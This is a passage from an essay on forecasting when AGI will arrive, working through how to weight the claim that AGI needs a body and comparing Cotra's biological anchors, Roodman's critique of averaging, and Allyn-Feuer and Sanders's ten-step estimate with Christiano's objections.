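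Averaging the delay gives the correct mean arrival date. The means with and without the need for a body differ by 19.8 years, and adding 30 percent of that, or 5.9 years, to the mean for the case where no body is needed gives the mixture's mean exactly. But adding 5.9 years to every date would rule out AGI until late 2032, so this method doesn't give the right chance of AGI by a particular year.

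### How much depends on *p*

The chance of AGI by any given date changes linearly with *p*. In the example, each extra ten points of credence in the necessity claim takes 2.8 points off the chance of AGI by 2030. The median doesn't change linearly, and its response depends on how long a body would take. In the table below, the middle column uses the needed case from the example. The last column instead uses the other forecaster's assumption that needing a body adds 30 years to the not-needed case.

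| Credence in the necessity claim | Median with the example's needed case | Median if a body adds exactly 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 years | 6.9 years |
| 30% | 8.2 | 10.6 |
| 50% | 10.4 | 31.2 |
| 70% | 13.2 | 33.6 |
| 100% | 18 | 36 |

Under the example's assumptions about the case where AGI needs a body, the median rises steadily with *p* but reaches only 18 years even when the claim is certain. A forecaster who expects a median of 36 years therefore has to assume a longer delay as well as a higher *p*.

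With a fixed 30-year delay, the median barely moves at first and then jumps. At a credence of 30 percent it is 10.6 years, and it would be the same if a body took a thousand years to build, because the not-needed case has a weight of 70 percent and can bring the total probability to 50 percent by itself. That takes longer as the credence rises. The median is about 16 years at 40 percent and about 23 years at 45 percent. It passes 30 years at roughly 47 percent, because after that the not-needed case can't bring the total to 50 percent before the delay ends.

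At this point, the view that AGI is decades away becomes roughly right about the median, if it is also right about the length of the delay. It would still be wrong about the early years, because a credence of 50 percent leaves a 17 percent chance of AGI by 2030 even with the 30-year delay.

The jump is also a reason not to rely on the median alone. Two forecasters with credences of 40 and 50 percent give similar chances of AGI by 2030, 21 and 17 percent, but their medians are 15 years apart. Ord has a similar complaint about single dates. Kokotajlo's forecast had a median four years away, but gave a 10 percent chance that AI would match top human experts within a year and a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 25. Ord thinks a policymaker who heard "four years" would take it to mean something like three to five.

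### Are the weights made up?

The main objection to this view is that nobody knows the value of *p*. A forecaster picks 30 percent more or less by feel, puts it through a formula and gets a median of 8.2 years, which looks like a measurement.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the general form of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar cases, such as car insurers have for drivers, or a reliable theory, such as astronomers have for the motion of asteroids. Without either, they call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite a 2022 tournament in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, who have excellent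 records of prediction. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using extinction forecasts in public policy, but not to forecasting clearly defined AI milestones. In some ways, *p* is more like an extinction estimate than the date of a milestone, because there is no record of past claims about what minds require and how many proved true. I think the objection is right that no method can show that *p* should be 30 percent rather than 20 or 40.

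A forecaster still has to choose a weight for the necessity claim. Ignoring the claim sets *p* to zero, and adding 30 years to every date sets it to 100 percent. Both values are much more extreme than 30 percent and have no better basis. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners prepare for a range of plausible and important scenarios instead of debating precise probabilities. That is sensible advice for writing contingency plans, but someone who has to divide a budget between preparing for early AGI and preparing for late AGI needs some idea of how likely each one is.

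The forecast is also less sensitive to *p* than the objection implies. If *p* is anywhere from 20 to 40 percent, the chance of AGI by 2030 is between 23 and 29 percent, and the median is between 7.3 and 9.2 years. The 90th percentile has a wider range, from 31 to 41 years. The spread of the two lognormals matters more for the early years, so a critic worried about invented numbers should probably question it first, though few people would think to. Changing the log standard deviation from 1 to 0.7 for both lowers the chance by 2030 to 20 percent, and changing it to 1.3 raises it to 30 percent.

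Using words instead of numbers wouldn't remove the guesswork, and it can cause misunderstandings. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the plan's chance of success at about 30 percent. In their report to President Kennedy, they wrote that it had "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant that the chance was not too good, but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

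Friedman and colleagues then tested how much information forecasters lose by using vague language. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 people had made about world politics between 2011 and 2015, and rounded them to the midpoints of a few broad categories. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened. On average, scores were 31 percent worse with two categories, 12 percent worse with three, and about 2 percent worse with seven equal categories. Superforecasters' scores worsened far more, by about 40 percent even with seven categories.

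For most people, nearly all the benefit comes from having more than two or three categories. This is a good reason to write "30 percent" instead of "possible", but gives little reason to distinguish 30 percent from 33. The evidence also covers only short-term questions. Forecasts were made an average of 76 days before the question closed, and none were made several years ahead.

*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2023) objects to rounding even when the number is a guess, because the error carries forward. If someone rounds the risk of famine in South Sudan from 12 percent to 10, every later calculation that uses it will be a sixth too low. The essay recommends keeping the precise number and reporting its resilience, meaning how little more evidence or thought would be likely to change it. For the necessity claim, a forecaster might write that *p* is 30 percent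 but could easily be 15 or 50 after a month of reading.

A more radical proposal is to replace probability with two measures, belief and plausibility. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you know of only one star among the six sides, so belief, which is Lohn's term for the strength of the evidence for a star, is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. The difference between belief and plausibility represents what you don't know.

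Lohn suggests describing an opinion with three numbers that add up to one, for the evidence in favour, the evidence against and ignorance. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. Two forecasters could both give a 30 percent chance that AGI needs a body, one with 0.3, 0.7 and 0, and the other with 0.003, 0.007 and 0.99. The first thinks the evidence settles how likely the claim is, while the second has hardly any evidence, but the mixture formula treats them identically.

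A forecaster can partly make up for this weakness in the formula by running the calculation more than once. Suppose the evidence for the necessity claim has a weight of 0.1, the evidence against it 0.4, and ignorance 0.5. The probability is then 20 percent, the belief 10 percent and the plausibility 60 percent. Using belief and plausibility as a rough range for *p* gives a chance of AGI by 2030 of between 18 and 31 percent, and a median of between 6.6 and 11.7 years. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility aren't always proper limits on a probability, and admits that experts will find them just as hard to estimate. The method therefore makes ignorance more visible but still relies on guesswork.

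Another advantage of numerical forecasts is that people can check them, as a product manager at Metaculus argues in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that most had expected slower progress than occurred. Anyone can check the dates in a mixture the same way, but *p* is harder to check. The necessity claim is false if the first AGI has no body, but if the first AGI is a robot, a body may have been necessary or only the quicker route.

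## Biological Anchors: a weighted forecast and the dispute over averaging

The best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s also averaged rival hypotheses. Its author, Ajeya Cotra, was then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and is one of the three experts whose views Ord suggests mixing. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) weighted six hypotheses about how much computation training a transformative AI would take, then estimated when somebody could afford that much.

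Transformative AI (TAI) is software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's test was whether the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about the report, Cotra told Daniel Filan that a "virtual human" that did remote work about as well, cheaply and quickly as a person would be enough. TAI is therefore close to AGI, though it could still have some gaps in its abilities.

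### The anchors and their weights

Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. Her central estimate was that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. The anchors are different ways of using that speed to estimate the total computation that training would take.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does by age 32, which Cotra put at 10²⁴ operations, in the middle of Erdil's range. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because AI systems need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes.

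The evolution anchor counts the computation done by the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, that the average one had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, which performs 10⁴ operations a second, and that this went on for 10¹⁶ seconds. Multiplying the three gives 10⁴¹ operations.

Three more anchors assume a neural network that does ten times as many operations per second as the brain and learns in the usual way. They differ in horizon length, which is how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A system that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one that runs a business might have to wait years. The total computation is the operations per second times the seconds per attempt times the number of attempts, so an attempt that lasts a thousand times longer takes a thousand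 times more computation. Short horizons run up to about 17 minutes, medium ones up to 12 days and long ones up to 32 years.

The genome anchor also has a long horizon, but its network has only about 750 million adjustable numbers, one for each byte in the human genome, while the other networks would have hundreds of trillions. With fewer numbers to adjust, the system needs fewer attempts.

| Anchor | Middle estimate of operations needed | Weight |
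|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | More than any anchor predicts | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's probability that its anchor correctly predicts the least computation needed to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She called choosing the weights the most subjective part of the exercise, but she also used evidence. For instance, if 10²³ operations were enough, somebody would probably have built a transformative AI already, because DeepMind had used about that many to train its StarCraft program AlphaStar. Cotra ruled out such small amounts and partly ruled out amounts up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10 percent of the short-horizon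 anchor's, so she lowered their weights to match.

Cotra assigns the last 10 percent to the possibility that all the anchors are too low. She could imagine someone defending 25 percent, but not 50. She estimated that AlphaStar's training took less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do much more than a primitive jellyfish. She took this as a sign that engineers can do far better than evolution did.

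### From computation to dates

How much computation a project can afford in a given year depends on its budget and the price of computation. Cotra assumed that a billion dollars would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. After that, spending would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's output, and the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. By 2040, a project could afford about 5 × 10³⁰ operations.

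Better algorithms would meanwhile halve the compute needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. By 2040 the short-horizon anchor's middle estimate would therefore be affordable, but the medium-horizon anchor's would still be far too expensive.

The model then applies the mixture formula, with seven cases instead of two, to the chance that each anchor's requirement is affordable by a given year. The seventh case, in which all the anchors are too low, adds nothing because Cotra assumed that transformative AI wouldn't then arrive this century. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the resulting probabilities as about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

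### Where a body would fit

None of the anchors assumes that AGI needs a body. The lifetime anchor counts the computation in a growing child's brain but leaves out the body that gives the brain something to learn from. The 10 percent that Cotra gave to "none of these" doesn't cover the need for a body either. She defined it as the chance that all the anchors fail even if developers have the data and training environments they need, and a body is a way of getting those.

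Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defends the report in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, but agrees that it treats computation as the only major obstacle. He thinks transformative AI could take much longer if data and environments for some crucial tasks are extremely hard to get. The claim that AGI needs a body would affect the forecast through this possibility.

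A forecaster should divide every anchor into a case where AGI needs a body and a case where it doesn't, rather than add the need for a body as another anchor with its own weight. A separate anchor would overlap with the existing ones, because AGI might need a body and also need only short-horizon training. If AGI doesn't need a body, it can arrive once the computation is affordable. Otherwise it also has to wait for a suitable body, so it arrives on the later of the two dates.

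The forecaster could use the same *p* for every anchor, but the delay might differ between anchors. Cotra expected that long-horizon training would have to run much faster than human speed to finish in a reasonable time. A simulated body could run that fast, but a physical robot couldn't.

### Roodman's objection

David Roodman reviewed a draft of the report in April 2020 and mainly criticized the averaging. He argued that the anchors contradict each other, although they are all supposed to measure the same thing, the computation that transformative AI requires. Averaging them discards the information that they should agree. A Bayesian statistician combines several uncertain measurements of one quantity by multiplying their probability curves point by point and rescaling the result so that the total probability is one.

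Multiplying the bell curves for two measurements gives a narrower bell curve. Its centre is an average of the two centres, with more weight on the more precise measurement. When the curves hardly overlap, the product can lie in the gap between them, where both had little probability. Roodman called this weird, and he wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way of reconciling the anchors more than to apply the rule mechanically. He suggested a single model with two levels of training, in which evolution or a community of AI researchers searches for a good design, and each design then learns through a childhood or a training run.

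Multiplying is the right way to combine measurements. If two surveyors measure the river that the town's bridge has to cross, both results are evidence about the same width. The planner's two forecasts of the opening date, however, depend on different assumptions. One assumes that the town needs a permit, and the other assumes that it doesn't. Only one of these assumptions is true, so multiplying the forecasts would give the opening date for a town that both needs a permit and doesn't.

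Cotra's defenders reply that her anchors are like the two permit cases. Short-horizon and long-horizon training can't both describe the first transformative AI developers can build, so the two estimates don't need to agree. Cotra's definition of the weights supports this reply, because each weight is the probability that a particular anchor is right about the minimum.

The objection still partly applies to the anchors as she defined them. She counts an anchor as correct if the computation needed falls within its range, however developers train the system. The middle estimates for the genome and medium-horizon anchors are only a factor of ten apart, and their ranges are wide, so the computation for one training run could fall within both. The necessity claim doesn't have this problem, because it is either true or false once a forecaster has said what counts as a body.

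### Earliest and latest dates

Another suggestion in the discussion of Roodman's review is that, when several developments can all occur, AGI arrives on the date of the earliest if any one of them is enough, and on the date of the last if it requires all of them.

Suppose two such developments each have an independent 50 percent chance of happening by 2035. The chance that at least one happens by then is 75 percent, and the chance that both do is 25 percent. Averaging the two forecasts gives 50 percent, which is wrong whether AGI needs both developments or just either one.

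In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review of the forecast's record, Scott Alexander describes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, for basing the forecast on whichever method succeeds first. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did because either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find a better method first. A forecaster who thinks robots are one of several routes to AGI should likewise use the earliest date among those routes.

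### Three averaging rules compared

The difference between the rules is easiest to see when the two cases are far apart. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI around the start of 2033 if it doesn't need a body and around the start of 2053 if it does, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it does. Each forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, so it gives AGI about a 95 percent chance of arriving within four years of the expected date.

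The forecaster could average the probabilities, as in the mixture formula, or multiply the curves, as Roodman describes. The forecaster could also average the quantiles, taking a weighted average, 70 to 30, of the two medians, of the two 10th percentiles, and so on.

| Rule | Median | Chance of AGI before 2036 | Chance of AGI from 2038 to 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | Early 2034 | 65% | Under 1% |
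| Multiply the curves | Start of 2043 | Almost 0% | Over 99% |
| Average the quantiles | Start of 2039 | 7% | 69% |

Multiplying makes the forecaster nearly certain that AGI will arrive in a decade when its arrival is very unlikely in both cases. The result also doesn't depend on *p*, so it would be the same whether the credence were 5 percent or 95. Averaging the quantiles does use *p*, but here it only adds six years, or 30 percent of the 20-year gap, to every date in the not-needed case. The cautious forecaster made the same mistake by adding 3.6 years to every date.

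Of the three rules, only averaging the probabilities suits a claim that is either true or false. Multiplying would suit two independent estimates of the brain's operations per second. Averaging quantiles can be reasonable when several forecasters have each considered every possibility and their differences are mostly noise.

The errors are harder to notice with wide curves like those in the earlier worked example, where the mixture had a median of 8.2 years and a 26 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Averaging the quantiles gives a median of 9.6 years and a 19 percent chance. Multiplying the two bell curves for the logarithm of the wait gives 10.4 years and 9 percent. Multiplying the curves for the wait in ordinary years gives a median of only 6.3 years, so the result of multiplication also depends on the choice of scale.

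Averaging the probabilities of two narrow cases produces a forecast with two humps, in this example one in the 2030s and a smaller one in the 2050s. Cotra disliked such forecasts. She told Filan that people tended to expect AI either any day now or in about 70 years, and that they should spread their probabilities out more, given how little anyone knew. The forecaster should do this by widening the forecast for each case. Averaging the dates also fills the gap between the humps, but it takes probability away from the early years, where the forecaster had good reason to put it.

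### What happened by 2026

Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026 and judged its median of about 2050 to be roughly twenty years too late. But he thought Cotra got most of the difficult parts right. AI had improved largely because companies used more computation, as she expected, and her estimates of spending and hardware prices were fairly close.

The main error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the actual rate was about 200 percent, which means efficiency tripled every year. This error and some smaller ones in the same direction led Cotra to underestimate the growth of effective computation, which is the amount of computation adjusted for how well algorithms use it. The forecast had it growing 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effective computation by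 about 600 and the second by about 140,000.

Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't work directly on reducing the computation it needed before anyone had built it. Alexander points out that matching the old program was an easy task by then, with few improvements left to find, and that progress was faster on harder tasks. Cotra warned in the report that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model.

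Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* built on Cotra's model and allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which brought the median forward to 2043. According to Alexander, Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 when John Crox put in more recent figures for the growth of computation and algorithms.

The choice of anchors mattered much less. Most of the criticism Cotra received by 2021 was about the anchors' weights, with some people insisting that the lifetime anchor would be enough and others that nothing below the evolution anchor would be. But Alexander finds that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out.

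The weights can still matter. When Cotra gave all the anchors equal weight, the median was similar, but the chances of transformative AI within five and ten years were quite different. A forecast with only two cases also can't rely on the same cancelling, because the possibility that AGI needs a body can only make the forecast later, and no opposite case balances it.

Karnofsky had recommended using the report only to set rough limits on the dates, but even those limits now look too late. He had little sympathy for forecasts that gave transformative AI more than a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2036. Metaculus forecasters had reached a 50 percent chance of AGI arriving by 2033, although their target is somewhat different. In March 2026 Cotra wrote, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that the forecasts she had made seven weeks earlier for AI's software engineering abilities in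 2026 already seemed much too conservative.

A forecaster deciding whether *p* should be 20 or 40 percent should therefore check the assumed speed of progress first. In the worked example, the choice of *p* changes the chance of AGI by 2030 by only about six points. If progress is twice as fast as assumed, so that both median waits are halved, the chance rises from 26 to 49 percent and the overall median wait falls from 8.2 to 4.1 years.

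Forecasts should also use a range for the speed of progress. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Her forecast spread its probability over more than 20 powers of ten of computation, but it still gave less than a 10 percent chance of arrival as early as the median date that many forecasters had by 2026.

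## The view that capable robots are one required step among many

Cotra's forecast treats the price of computation as the main obstacle to transformative AI. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), their entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders instead list ten required steps, estimate the chance of achieving each by 2043, and multiply the chances together. One of the steps is cheap, capable robots.

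They forecast transformative AGI, which goes well beyond cognitive AGI. They define it as AI that can quickly learn nearly all valuable tasks, including plumbing and nursing as well as desk work, and do them for no more than a person would cost. An AI that outperformed every scientist but cost $10,000 an hour wouldn't count. In an online discussion of the paper, Sanders wrote that the odds of AGI by 2043 were "much, much higher" than the odds of transformative AGI.

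### The ten steps

| Step | Chance by 2043, if the steps above succeed | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and make them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
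| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.40% |

The chance that three steps A, B and C all happen is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B). Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so it may be very different from the chance of that step on its own.

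Each of the last five rows gives the chance that an event won't delay transformative AGI past 2043, which is higher than the chance that the event won't happen. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40 percent, but the chance that one causes such a delay at 30 percent.

The forecast depends heavily on the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give transformative AGI a 41 percent chance of arriving by 2100, but Sanders guessed about 3 percent by 2053. He thought twenty years was very short for everything developers had to solve and build.

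### Why robots get 60 percent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the $25 an hour that an AI worker may cost and a price of about $200,000 per robot. At that rate, a robot would earn back its price in 8,000 hours, or about 11 months of work around the clock, before repairs, electricity and computation. They estimate that the world would need about 40 million robots a year, which would cost $8 trillion at that price.

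Sanders didn't think existing robots could do most physical jobs even with a human-level mind in control. Human bodies repair themselves, last for decades, use little energy and have excellent sensors. He also pointed out that many people would gladly operate robots remotely for $1 an hour, yet hardly any company employs them. If robots lacked only intelligence, companies could already supply it cheaply by hiring these people.

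This is good evidence that adding a clever program to a 2023 robot wouldn't have been enough. It doesn't show exactly what was missing, because a remote operator also has to cope with delayed video and little or no sense of touch. But Brooks's work on robot hands suggests that touch is a problem for robots too.

This step requires robots because the definition of transformative AGI includes physical jobs, which the robots would do. The paper tells readers who think robots are unnecessary to give the step a probability of 100 percent. The claim that AGI needs a body, by contrast, is about learning.

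The 40 percent for fast learning comes closer to that claim. Sanders reasoned that DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn board games quickly because a computer can simulate the game and tell who has won. A computer can't simulate a street as accurately, and finding out what causes a crash is expensive. Where simulation isn't good enough, a system has to act in the real world, see what happens, and use the result to decide what to try next. Running many copies helps less when each attempt depends on the one before. Sanders found it hard to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practising on thousands of children at once.

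A forecaster who accepted the 40 percent and then lowered their estimate further because AGI might need a body would therefore count some of the same difficulty twice.

### Is a robot needed, and will it be ready?

Someone who is certain that robots don't matter would give the robot step a probability of 100 percent. That raises the total forecast only from 0.40 to 0.67 percent, because the other nine steps keep it low.

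A forecaster who is unsure whether AGI needs robots should choose a factor between 60 and 100 percent. Let *R* be the chance that good enough robots exist by the deadline if all the other steps succeed. If AGI doesn't need robots, which has probability 1 − *p*, the robot step can't hold it up and the factor is 1. If it does need them, the factor is *R*. The weighted average is

(1 − *p*) + *p* × *R*

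With a credence of 30 percent and an *R* of 60 percent, this is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, and the total becomes 0.59 percent. The mixture formula gives the same result if the other steps are equally likely to succeed whether or not AGI needs robots.

| Credence that AGI needs robots | Robot factor by 2043 | Total by 2043 | Robot factor by 2100 | Total by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.40% | 0.90 | 41% |
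| 30% | 0.88 | 0.59% | 0.97 | 44% |
| 0% | 1 | 0.67% | 1 | 46% |

The two probabilities in the factor are easy to confuse because both seem to show how much robots should lower the forecast. *R* depends on how quickly engineers make progress, so it rises with a later deadline, from 60 percent by 2043 to 90 percent by 2100 in the paper's estimates. The credence *p* is about what AGI requires, so it doesn't change with the deadline. In the bridge example, the chance that the town has its permit rises every year, but the chance that it needs one stays at 30 percent until somebody checks the rules.

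Multiplying the forecast by 0.3 would make no sense, because it would mean that AGI can arrive only if it needs a body. Multiplying it by 0.7 sets *R* to zero, which is correct only if there is no chance that a suitable body will exist by the deadline. A fixed 30-year delay rests on that assumption.

In the earlier worked example, with median waits of 6 and 18 years, the chance of AGI by the end of 2043 is 85 percent if it doesn't need a body and 48 percent if it does. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an *R* of 56 percent, close to the 60 percent that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give robots. Yet the example's overall chance of AGI by then is 74 percent, nearly 200 times theirs. Almost all of that gap comes from their different target and their other nine steps.

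For the claim that AGI needs a body, 60 percent may be too low, because training AI would not require making 40 million robots a year. But the robots would have to be ready early enough for the AI to learn from them, so a perfect robot in December 2042 would be too late for a system that needed five years of practice.

### Does a long list make anything look unlikely?

Yudkowsky calls this style of forecasting the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies out to about 1.6 percent. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

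Anyone who had seen Trump survive four stages had learned that he was a stronger candidate than they had thought, so they should have raised his chances of surviving the last two. Yudkowsky thinks that forecasters often forget this adjustment, and that those who remember it make it too small, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one. He adds that they tend to overlook other routes to the same outcome and avoid probabilities close to 100 percent. Avoiding high probabilities lowers the total more as the list gets longer. Ten steps at 90 percent each give a total of only 35 percent, and a total of 90 percent would require about 99 percent for every step.

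Yudkowsky also criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance of reviving people whose bodies had been frozen after death. Kaufman answered that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performed before anyone called it a fallacy. In the same discussion, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

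Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities will almost always give a small number. They don't think this makes their framework a trick, because they estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded. Their 46 percent estimate for chips and power, for example, is much higher than it would otherwise be, because they expect a world close to transformative AGI to build factories and power stations far faster than today's world does.

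That adequately answers the general complaint that the steps are correlated, but some of the numbers could still be wrong. One reader argued that if chip production had grown enormously, much less of it would depend on Taiwan, so a war there would do less damage than the paper assumes. Sanders called this a great criticism and agreed that their estimate of the risk from war might be too high. But the correction would be small, because even ruling out any delay from war would raise the total only to 0.57 percent.

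### Can strength in one step make up for weakness in another?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the most damaging objection in a comment on the paper. He argued that most of the steps make AGI easier but are not strictly necessary. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are. If the quantities are independent and follow bell curves, all five are above average 1 time in 32, but their sum is above average half the time, because high values can make up for low ones.

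Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had used conditional probabilities. Christiano correctly answered that this doesn't help. In his example, learning that four of the quantities are above average doesn't change the chance that the fifth is too, so the conditional probabilities still multiply to 1 in 32. That is the correct chance that all five are above average, but their sum can be high even when some of them aren't.

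Robots are a good example of such a trade-off. In Christiano's view, how good the robots must be depends entirely on how good the AI is. A very powerful AI might manage with existing bodies, and a less powerful one with humanoids that cost millions of dollars each, while a weak AI would need bodies far better than ours. Sanders's point about remote operators is a fair reply for human-level AI, and Christiano conceded that he hadn't meant that such an AI could do human physical work with existing robots. Sanders's point is less convincing for an AI much more capable than any human operator.

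They also disagreed about how long learning takes. Christiano pointed out that people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, and pick up new ones, such as operating an unfamiliar machine, in tens of hours. If an AI needed 10,000 successive rounds of practice at a task that takes an hour, it could finish in a little over a year, with thousands of copies practising during each round. Sanders accepted nearly all of this. He agreed that learning wouldn't be an obstacle if AGI already existed, but said it could become one if the algorithms arrived in, say, 2038, only a few years before the deadline.

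His reply is reasonable, but it shows a weakness of the framework. A yes-or-no step doesn't record when it succeeds, and algorithms that arrive in 2028 leave ten more years for learning than algorithms that arrive in 2038. A forecaster could keep this information by giving each step a probability distribution over dates and working out when the last one finishes. The same method would work for a body that has to exist before training can start.

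Christiano also argued that if physical tasks are unusually hard to automate, AI will probably automate research and development first, which will then speed up work on robots. Both sides agreed that they differed mainly on how fast AI will improve itself. By this argument, slow progress in robotics doesn't rule out an early date for AGI unless AI research itself requires a body.

Another reader objected that the list includes events that could delay AGI but none that could hasten it, such as an international race or a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI. If three such events each had a 5 percent chance of happening, and any one of them were enough to deliver transformative AGI by 2043, the total would rise from 0.4 to about 14 percent. That assumption is generous, but even at 1 percent each, the total would be about 3 percent, eight times the original figure. Sanders agreed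 that including these events was reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

Cognitive AGI clearly doesn't require several of the steps. The first such system could be expensive, exist in small numbers and have no robots to control. Removing the steps for hourly cost, robots, and chips and power raises the estimate to 9 percent, and also removing the requirement to learn faster than humans raises it to 23 percent. Neither figure is a proper forecast, because the remaining estimates were made for a different target, but comparing them with the original 0.4 percent shows how much that target lowers the estimate.

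### How the assumptions look in late 2026

The lowest number in the list, the 16 percent for running costs, depends on a very high estimate of the brain's computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central estimate. They thought the first AGIs might need anywhere from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵. Sanders said that lowering the brain estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16 percent. An increase to 36 percent would raise the total to 0.9 percent, more than removing the robot step would.

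Christiano thought existing AI was evidence against the estimate, because computers could match people on many vision tests with a tiny fraction of the computation it implied, and self-driving cars ran on about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Sanders called the point about cars an excellent argument but was reluctant to change the estimate, because the cars still handled unfamiliar situations poorly.

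Progress since then makes 16 percent look too low. The step requires software and hardware to improve by a combined factor of at least 100,000. The combined gain is about fourfold a year, given the algorithmic progress that Alexander reported and the fall in hardware prices that Cotra assumed. At that rate, the improvement would take between eight and nine years, until around the end of 2031. Even if each doubling took twice as long, it would be complete in about 2040. However, these rates describe the cost of training AI, and the cost of running it may fall at a different rate.

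The 60 percent estimate for algorithms also looks low. Sanders said in 2023 that higher figures were completely reasonable. GPT-5 has since scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

The 60 percent estimate for robots would be too optimistic if Brooks was right in 2025 that even a profitable humanoid with minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Manufacturers would then have less than eight years to get from that machine to 40 million capable robots a year by 2043. But his argument is mainly about hands, so it doesn't justify an equally low estimate for simple bodies that an AI could use to learn.

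Suppose a forecaster in late 2026 raises the algorithm step to 90 percent, the learning step to 70 percent and the cost step to 80 percent, and leaves the other seven alone. The total becomes 5.2 percent, so transformative AGI by 2043 is still unlikely on the paper's framework. Removing the robot step raises the total to 8.7 percent, and a 30 percent credence that AGI needs robots gives 7.7 percent. These adjustments multiply the total by the same factors as before, but removing the robot step now adds 3.5 percentage points instead of 0.3. The more confident a forecaster is about the other steps, the more the chance of AGI by a given year depends on whether it needs a body.

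## The view that bodies can be left almost wholly out of the forecast

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included robots in their forecast because their target covered nursing and plumbing. Many forecasters who expect AGI sooner hardly mention bodies. They forecast cognitive work, and expect AI to take over AI research before most other jobs and the resulting systems to then solve robotics. Either they think AGI almost certainly doesn't need a body, or they think the need hardly matters because the wait for a body would be short.

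### Research first, robots afterwards

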